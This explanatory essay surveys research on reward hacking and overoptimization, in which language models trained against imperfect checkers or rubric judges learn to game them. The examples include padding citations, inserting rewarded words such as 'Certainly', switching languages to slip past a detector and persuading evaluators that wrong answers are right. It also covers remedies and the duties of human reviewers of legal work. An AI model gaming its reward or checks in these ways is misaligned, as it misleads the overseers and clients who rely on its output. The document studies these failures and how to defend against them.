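The checker has not changed, but its error rate has risen from 1.4% to 86% because the model now writes mostly the kind of draft that the checker misjudges. A real model would also get better at writing good drafts, which would slow the rise in the error rate.

### The measured curve

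*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this effect. It studies reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the answers rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

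They fitted a formula to the large model's score R for each of two methods:

- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)
- best-of-n, where the model writes n drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest score: R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output has moved from where it started. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how fast the small model's errors reduce them. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. The best-of-n formula was chosen from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

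The finding has held up with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human, and its own formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### How the errors grow with a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the same problem with rubric rewards. Their questions came from medicine and science, so the exact figures may not carry over to law or finance. They used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini applied the rubrics in two of the runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in two others. Three still stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but their grades were not used in training.

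Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the newly credited criteria, which are those the checker had rejected at the previous test and now accepted. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three stronger judges reject. If the checker newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject the same 13, the rate is 65%.

| | Weak checker, start of training | Weak checker, end of training | Strong checker, throughout |
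|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, most of the new progress that the weak checker counted did not appear in any of the stronger judges' assessments. With the strong checker, this share stayed lower and did not trend upwards.

In the model's answers before training, the weak checker wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. Those are shares of all criteria, whereas the exploitation rate counts only new credits, so the jump from 10% to 39% mostly reflects the different denominators. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence of growing errors, though it could come partly from real improvement running out, which would leave a larger share of errors among the new credits. But an outside test suggests that the answers got worse. On HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that Gunjal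 and colleagues also used, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong checker kept nearly all of its gain.

Larger models did not avoid the problem. With the weak checker, the exploitation rate in medicine rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

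### Three ways a checker gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 diagnose the wrongly credited criteria, more than 53,000 in total. The errors fall into three types of roughly equal size. The legal illustrations here are invented:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%). The criterion asks whether a memo says that notice must be in writing and must arrive within 14 days. The memo mentions only the writing, and the checker accepts it.
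- Treating something unstated as stated (35%). The criterion asks the memo to explain why a court might refuse to enforce a liability limit. The memo says that a court might refuse but gives no reason, and the checker fills in the reason itself.
- Imprecise matching (29%). The criterion asks for the rule that warranty claims expire 42 days after closing. The memo has a paragraph on the importance of time limits, and the checker accepts the topic in place of the rule.

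The last type resembles Verma's finding that models accept the wrong page of a decision because it covers the right subject.

The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger checker therefore makes fewer errors but still makes every type. Rubric writers can also reduce errors, for example by splitting a compound criterion into separate ones, which should prevent many errors of the first type.

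### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

A strong checker can apply a rubric correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong checker. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

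On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. In the researchers' sample, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria met by including a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors and other faults. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

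The effect may be smaller than this result suggests. Judges working without the rubric were told to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down long answers with several mistakes, the same faults that training had made worse. The judges were also models, and no clinician made the same comparison. The trained model did better on HealthBench, but HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, with 76% of its weight on what an answer includes, so it probably misses the same faults.

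A legal rubric of the same kind would reward a memo that mentions every possible defence, limitation period and contrary case, though two accurate pages may serve the client better.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, researchers cannot observe true quality, and a judge has many biases at once. To work around this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward. One judge graded each answer with a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs.

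The model exploited the bias in six of the eight. The combined reward kept climbing, while the score from the rubric alone levelled off or fell. This started as early as step 68, for blessing phrases in health answers, and as late as steps 460 and 478, for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues found that the model tended to learn to exploit a bias sooner if the favored feature was already more common in good answers. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and the model took longest to exploit it. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it makes sense because training on the task itself also spreads any habit that goes along with good work. If the same holds for legal writing, a model would quickly learn to exploit a checker's bias toward confident, citation-heavy prose, since good briefs tend to be written that way.

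Training with the self-praise bias lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bias raised it to 47.4. On instruction-following, the score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 with the bias and rose to 33.3 without it. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general test scored by a model judge, the instruction-following model trained with the bias did slightly better than the one trained without it. The bonus for self-praise was large and artificial, so the experiment shows what a bias can do, not how often real judges have one this strong.

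### A task where the true reward is known

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the quality of an explanation exactly. The task is based on access policies, which are sets of rules that allow or block an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the requested tool and the user's role. The model states the decision and cites the features that explain it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can check them all and find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The true reward is high if the explanation cites the features that matter and no others.

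The work resembles a small part of legal reasoning, in which a lawyer has to name the facts that decide a case and leave out the irrelevant ones.

The researchers then built seven degraded checkers, each with one defect that real checkers have. Before any training, they measured each checker's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations of different quality, with a tie counting as half. A perfect checker has a selection error of 0, and a coin toss has 0.5. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, whose true score started at 0.731, against each checker for 150 steps. Two figures in the table are from two separate runs.

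| Checker | Defect | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons and checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features guarantee the decision, but ignores extra ones | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Checks how many of the needed features appear, but ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
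| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse groups | Cannot tell certain similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | A language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The figure for the model judge comes from a separate set of cases, and the range for the outdated policy depends on which rule is missing.)

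Training followed four patterns:

- Padding. The sufficiency and recall-only checkers could not see surplus features, so the model cited more and more of them. In one run, the sufficiency checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A typical explanation late in training cited eight features when three decided the case.
- Starvation. With the outcome-only checker, nearly every draft soon earned full marks. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing.
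- Dilution. Random noise weakened the training signal without rewarding any particular trick. At 5% noise the true score still reached 0.821, but at 30% it fell to 0.641.
- No measurable harm. The last three checkers in the table ranked explanations nearly correctly, and the models they trained did about as well as those trained on the exact reward.

Hu and colleagues' model also used padding when it repeated real statutes. The "no harm" result should be applied to law with care, because a checker that lacks one rule may do little damage on average but still be wrong in every case that depends on that rule. Those may be the cases a client brings.

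The researchers repeated the experiments with different software, a second model and several other changes. The four patterns recurred, and training against the sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, though the loss was more than twice its standard error in only seven. The size of the loss did not replicate. It was about 0.22 relative to training on the exact reward in the original experiments, but between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repeats. The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, including the precision of the model's weights, but none accounted for it.

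A formula relating the loss to the selection error also held only in part. As it predicted, checkers that overrate explanations did more harm per unit of selection error than checkers that underrate them, but its constants did not hold. All the trained models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. An attempt to repeat the training on 14 real public policies failed because the task was so easy that the model had little left to learn.

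### Are noisy checkers good enough?

Two other papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how accurate a checker has to be. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they reversed every result for a group of drafts with a set probability, the noise rate. At noise rates of up to 20%, the model's final score was within 1 percentage point of the score from training on clean results. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

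The arithmetic of GRPO explains why the model tolerates so much. Reversing a group's results turns each draft's advantage A into −A. The average push on a draft is then

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 20%, training still pushes in the right direction on average, with 60% of the original strength. At 50%, the push disappears.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, reached a more worrying conclusion by planting systematic errors in the checker. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. False rejections only delayed learning. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and both models still learned arithmetic. One switched to Chinese, and the other repeated words until the language detector no longer recognised its answers as English.

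False acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the model stopped improving early. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, but it also stopped improving before reaching its potential. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model began writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

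The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. For the trigger phrases, the outcome depended on how often the model already used the phrase and whether the phrase usually appeared with right or wrong answers.

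The two sets of results are compatible, because Egashira and colleagues also found that moderate random noise only slows training, and Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. Plesner and colleagues' test with real model judges is also consistent with both sets of results. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 on clean results. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the model's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising.

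The evidence suggests that legal and financial checkers make patterned errors, not random ones. Verma's judges accepted pages on the right topic, and Mahmoud and colleagues' checkers made the same three types of mistake in both subjects. Training's tolerance of 20% random noise therefore offers little reassurance about a model judge that is wrong 20% of the time.

Even random noise can do more harm when a score has many parts. Arunkumar and colleagues applied 15% noise separately to each of ten features, so it changed at least one feature in 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A rubric with dozens of criteria has a similar weakness.

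False rejections may also do more harm in law than in arithmetic. Training against a citation lookup that rejects every case with only a Westlaw number would probably teach a model to stop citing such cases. The model's pass rate would recover, so Egashira and colleagues would call the effect a mere delay, but the model's briefs would leave out good authority.

### Remedies during training

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error before training. A developer of a legal checker could take a good memo, make versions with padding, a missing reason or the wrong authority, and count how often the checker prefers a worse version. This audit takes few resources compared with training, and it would expose a checker that fails to detect padding. In their experiments, the audit and a short trial run together predicted which pattern would appear.

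It is less clear how well audits work elsewhere. Egashira and colleagues' results show that an ordinary accuracy test is not enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that judges with similar accuracy on a fixed test could have very different effects in training. Selection error is a better measure because it covers deliberately bad work, but an audit can include only the tricks somebody has thought of.

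An audit may also suggest a better way to use the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer reward plausibility over correctness. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, its false acceptance rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Having the judge answer first could work well for a question such as when an appeal is due, but it would help less with a contract clause, which can be drafted well in many ways.

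A judge that never supplies the reward can show when the reward has stopped tracking quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded a separate set of answers. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. Sonnet's score then began to fall from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%.

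But a second judge can share the first one's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models against small judges that had learned from the reasoning of a much stronger one. The trained models also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge and from GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, outranked several leading models of the time on a public creative-writing test. A useful held-out check should therefore use a different method, not just a different model. A judge without the rubric can catch faults that the rubric omits, and a set of questions with known answers does not depend on a judge's preferences.

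If an exact check exists but costs too much to run at every step, the developer can run it at only some steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker at one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the model kept the trick but learned to combine it with correct work.

If true quality rises and then falls during training, a developer can stop early and keep the version from the peak. The training reward keeps rising after the peak, so the developer can't use it to find the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model, worked much like early stopping and gave no better true score at a given distance from that model.

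Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' score. However, a model that had learned a bad rubric would score just as well.

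Another option is to look for the hacking itself. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs, compares early answers with late ones and estimates when hacking began. Its best version detected hacking in all six test runs, and its estimates were usually close to the reference date. Simpler monitors that read answers one at a time missed three. Every test run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

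Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't improve the reward, so a run that peaks at a poor level still leaves the developer with a poor model.

Arunkumar and colleagues advise adding a precision term, which penalises padding, to any reward that checks only whether the needed reasons appear. For a brief, the program could divide the number of different relevant authorities by the total number of citations. A brief with eight citations to different authorities, three of them relevant, would score 3/8, and repeating one of the three would lower the score to 3/9. The program still needs a reliable way to tell which authorities are relevant. The penalty also stops only padding, and a model may switch to another trick.

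Yang, Guo and colleagues tried a more general defence. At each step, the program ignores a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, so no single trick works every time. Every draft in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions. Scores still declined after their peak, but by less. The method cannot help with a fault that none of the criteria covers.

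### When a model revises until it passes

The checker's mistakes still accumulate when a developer only sends failed drafts back for revision, without changing the model. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in true quality when a program merely picked the highest-scoring of many drafts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of such methods and proposes relying less on the top score.

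Revising a draft with a checker's feedback can be worse than picking among independent drafts, because the model can tailor its revision to the feedback. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models with flawed written instructions exploited the flaw in 50% to 70% of cases without any training. Asking the model to criticise its own output and then rewrite the instructions typically reduced this exploitation by more than 90%. A law firm could use this method to find weak criteria, though a lawyer should approve any change, since the model might remove a sound criterion that is merely hard to meet.

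Most of the remedies have a counterpart here:

| Remedy | During training | During revision |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Measure selection error before the first run | The same, including drafts revised to satisfy the checker |
| Held-out judge | Grade a sample of answers at intervals | Check the final draft once, without sending comments back |
| Early stopping | Keep the version from the peak | Limit the number of attempts, then send the draft to a person |
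| Padding penalty | Add it to the reward | Flag citations and paragraphs that a revision has added |
| Random hiding of criteria | Ignore some criteria at each step | Keep some criteria out of the feedback |
| Likelihood with and without the rubric | Use it to choose when to stop | No use, because the model does not change |

The limit on attempts is the easiest of these to apply. In the earlier example, where the checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad drafts, allowing three attempts instead of ten cuts the chance that a bad draft gets through from about 40% to 14%. Adding a separate final check with the same error rate would cut the 40% to 2% if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. They probably would not be if both checkers were similar language models.

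Some systems save what they learn from revision in a standing prompt. As with training, a trick that satisfies the checker can then carry over into every later brief, instead of affecting only one client. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose prompt changed automatically to satisfy a judge of its explanations. One change raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Such a trick is much easier to remove from a prompt than from a model's weights, because a person can read the prompt and restore the previous version.

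## What is left for the human reviewer

After the automated checks have run on a draft, the human reviewer has two jobs. One is to judge whatever the checks did not cover, such as whether an argument suits the client or whether a report defines its market sensibly. The other is to catch errors that the checks were meant to find but missed.

Reviewers who only read the draft closely will miss some errors. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors of commission, which appear in the text, from errors of omission. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source, but nothing in a brief points to a controlling decision it omits. Williams concludes that the only way to find such a gap is to redo the work.

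An experienced lawyer may already know a case that the draft omits. Reviewers can also catch some omissions, with little extra work, by listing the main issues and authorities before opening the draft and then comparing. Model judges wrongly accepted far fewer answers when they had to commit to their own answer first, and the same habit may well help people.

### When two checks miss the same errors

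Suppose two checkers each miss 40% of errors. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they fail on the same items, the second checker adds nothing and the pair still misses 40%. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for model judges picking the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In the 40% example, that correlation gives a joint miss rate of 29%, compared with 16% if errors were independent and 40% if they were perfectly correlated. At the judges' own error rate of about 8%, when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the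 time.

Choosing the second judge from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, so the evidence is mixed. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of judge, and little gain from running one after the other.

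Leading models shared few errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one test. The three best models on their own scored 93.3%.

None of these tests used legal documents. But model judges have made the same types of mistake in other subjects, so 29% is probably a better guess than 16% for two model judges checking a brief. Pairing a model judge with a text search should work better, because the search catches an altered quotation however plausible it sounds.

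Several human reviewers can also miss the same error. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* describes a Kansas case in which a federal judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over AI-assisted briefs. Three of the four had signed the briefs without checking them, so their signatures added no protection.

### A trial with law students

Williams found no body of evidence on how often reviewers catch the errors in AI-assisted legal work. The most informative recent experiment concerns debt collection. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask a US court to rule in its favor by default. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each of these requests from companies that buy unpaid debts, although the files average 55 pages and must meet more than a dozen requirements.

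*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the amount should have been lower. Careful human review is therefore a higher standard than the review courts actually provide.

The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1 that marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", explains why, and quotes the case file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students randomly assigned the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time than those without it.

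Recall and precision varied by requirement:

| Requirement | Defects | Recall, unaided | Recall, aided | Precision, unaided | Precision, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and lawsuit filed in time | 32 | 91% | 97% | 41% | 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% | 34% | 57% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% | 46% | 49% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% | 30% | 57% |
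| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% | 12% | 21% |

The assistant mostly reduced false alarms. It also raised recall on some requirements, though several of these changes amount to only one or two cases. Part of the gain may come from speed, because the software marked as satisfied any requirement that a student had not reached within ten minutes.

Aided students still caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some on items that unaided students got right. They were 1 to 3 points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements in the study, but 2 points less accurate on the seventh, whether the amount matched the complaint. Their overall advantage was small, and Worledge and colleagues could not rule out that it was due to chance.

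The students were new to the task, and court attorneys might use the assistant better. The task also suited automation, since every requirement was on a checklist and the evidence was in the file. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well people review a legal argument or a market forecast.

### Passages, explanations and green ticks

The evidence a tool shows can matter as much as its verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

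Both the paragraphs and the explanation saved time. People judged about as accurately with the paragraphs as with the full article, but with the explanation they accepted more answers and missed more errors. The explanations were biased because the prompt told the model to justify the answer. Many tools do something similar when they explain why a source supports a sentence, and Verma's models invented such explanations for wrong pages. A citation checker should therefore show the cited passage before any verdict or explanation.

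Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers are right. More recently, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that trained models earned undeservedly high scores from model judges that were not used in the training. A reviewer should expect the errors left in a well-trained model's draft to be more persuasive than average.

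There is less direct evidence on whether a passed automated check makes people read less. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people checked claims in data-driven articles with an automated tool. The tool was right about 44 of 45 sound claims but only 12 of 29 misleading ones. Its users were right about 42 of the sound claims and 15 of the misleading ones. Human review therefore left nearly half of the misleading claims undetected, mostly because users accepted them as verified. These figures don't show how the users would have done without the tool.

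Two other studies suggest that many people treat a pass as a reason to stop checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for literature reviews were willing to trust its summaries without further checking. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students said they relied on an "expert-verified" label on AI study materials instead of checking the materials themselves. That was reasonable while a tutor they knew did the checking, but the label could remain after the checking had become cursory. The study recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. On a brief, "quotation found on page 107" would be safer than a tick, because it makes clear that nobody has checked whether the quotation supports the argument.

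Warning reviewers to be careful has limited effect. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave marketing and sales professionals AI-written analyses of marketing data, warned them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, and asked them to find the errors. The participants often missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise. Dividing the analysis into steps and listing alternatives for each step helped somewhat.

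Reviewers may miss more errors than they realize. Participants in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) consistently overrated their ability to spot incorrect AI solutions. An employer can measure this ability by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many each reviewer catches.

### What a lawyer's signature promises

Whatever software a lawyer uses, the duty to the court belongs to the person who signs. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts represents four things:

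- the signer has read the document;
- as far as the signer knows and believes, the document has good grounds;
- its purpose is not delay;
- the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

The last item took effect on 15 June 2026. It also applies to people without lawyers, and a false representation can lead to penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court barred local courts from adding their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy.

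The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has described a more demanding duty. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. Quoting a California court, Judge Bush (2026) wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The Sixth Circuit fined the two lawyers $15,000 each, according to Straight Arrow News.

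Three weeks later, in *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a brief whose authorities all existed and could have passed a citation lookup. A lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, a legal AI tool, and then worked on the resulting draft for six hours. The brief quoted words that did not appear in its sources and said that the court had reversed a longer sentence that it had actually upheld. The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from it and ordered new briefs. It also held that he should not have left supervision of the AI's work to non-attorney staff.

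### Could an automated check discharge the duty?

Florida's rule does not prescribe how to check citations, so a signer could rely on a lookup. The representation would be true if every citation was correct, but false if the lookup missed a fake. The words "to the best of the signer's knowledge" appear only in the item about good grounds, so an honest mistake is not an obvious defence, although the court may choose not to impose a sanction. Software also cannot read the document for the signer.

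Under the Sixth Circuit's wording, even a perfect checker would not be enough, because the lawyer would still not have read the cases. It is less clear how strictly courts will apply that wording. The lawyers in *Whiting* had cited fake cases, so the court did not have to decide whether to punish a lawyer for accurately citing a case they had not read. A lawyer probably could not just delegate the job to software, since delegating it to a staff member was not enough in *Farris*.

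The American Bar Association is more flexible. As Williams explains, its 2024 Formal Opinion 512 allows less verification when experience with a tool gives a lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". An article in the National Law Review argues that this advice is wrong. Williams makes the more practical objection that a lawyer who has used a tool to summarise short documents has little evidence about how well it drafts arguments from long ones, and that the model may change without notice.

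There is a reasonable argument for letting software settle whether a citation exists. A lookup is better at this than a tired lawyer, and lawyers already use citators because nobody can read every later decision that mentions a case. The argument is much weaker for letting software decide whether a case supports a claim, since AI models used to check this miss many errors. Even if the models improve, courts will probably want a person who is answerable for the result.

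### Four ways to divide the work

No such rule requires a market analyst to read every source, so the analyst can choose what to review. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 factual statements, of which 50 are wrong. A checker misses 20 of the errors (40%) and flags the other 30, along with 95 of the correct statements (10%). A reviewer spends three minutes on each statement and catches 80% of the errors in the statements they read.

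Suppose also that the client's decision depends on 200 of the statements, and that these have the same error rate as the rest, so 10 of them are wrong. The table compares four plans, using averages.

| What the reviewer reads | Statements | Hours | Errors left | Errors left that affect the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Only the flags | 125 | 6.25 | 26 | 5.2 |
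| The flags and a random fifth of the passes | 300 | 15 | 22.8 | 4.6 |
| The flags and every pass that affects the decision | 300 | 15 | 22.8 | 2 |

Choosing which statements a human reviews by how much harm an error would do leaves as few serious errors as having the reviewer read everything, and takes less than a third of the time. This works only if someone can tell in advance which statements matter, which can be difficult because an error in a footnote may look harmless even when the whole forecast depends on it.

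Random sampling removes few errors, but it is the only one of the three cheaper plans that measures how often the checker wrongly passes a statement. If a careful reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen passed statements, the error rate among passed statements is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Regular sampling can also reveal that a model has learned a trick that the checker accepts. A firm would do well to combine the last two plans.

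The table assumes that reviewers are just as careful with a statement when they know it passed the checker. If knowing this lowers their catch rate among passed statements from 80% to 50%, reading everything leaves 16 errors instead of 10. Hiding the checker's verdict until the reviewer has judged the statement would help prevent this.

The Sixth Circuit's standard for court filings rules out reading only the flagged citations, and the 60-citation example gives a practical reason to read the rest. A lawyer can still use the flags to decide what to read first. Where full review costs too much, Williams suggests declining the task, doing it without the AI, or using the AI only for parts that are easy to verify. A general policy is not enough. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented citations even though the firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently.

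### Checking as the bottleneck

AI can write a brief in minutes, so review time increasingly limits how many briefs a firm can file. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray describes an economic model by Christian Catalini and two co-authors that extends this point to the whole economy. In the model, AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, so the shortage of human checking limits how much value firms get from AI. The economists also warn that competition pushes companies to release work before anyone has fully checked it. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure how much time firms spend on review.

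*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that checking an experiment's code for subtle bugs takes the same expertise as writing it, so AI shifts the work from production to inspection rather than removing it. The same seems true of spotting a missing precedent or a badly defined market. It is less true of checking a quotation or a payment date, which a person can do in seconds once the software has found the passage. Worledge and colleagues' students saved the most time on requirements of this kind. Automated checking also takes work, with the best agent in Liu and colleagues' citation test averaging 15.3 steps per excerpt.

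### Where the next reviewers will come from

Senior lawyers and analysts learned to spot mistakes partly by doing the routine work that AI now does. Koenecke and colleagues list "de-training" among the risks of AI for both lawyers and judges. Murray reports that Catalini worries about a "missing junior loop", in which firms hire fewer beginners and later run short of people who can check the AI. Catalini and his co-authors cite research that found employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That figure measures employment, so it is not evidence that the next generation will be worse at reviewing.

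One reply is that firms can teach reviewing directly. Junior lawyers who spent weeks on routine research often received little feedback, whereas a trainer can plant 20 errors in a brief and tell a trainee within the hour which ones they missed. The law students in the default judgment trial learned a narrow review task in 80 minutes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, so seeing fakes in training might encourage trainees to check.

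Practice with planted errors may teach reviewers to catch the kinds of errors a trainer knows how to plant. It seems less likely to teach them to spot omissions and bad strategy, because a reviewer then has to imagine a better document than the one on the screen. Beginners probably still need to write some briefs and build some forecasts without AI, and firms will have to pay for the extra time this takes.
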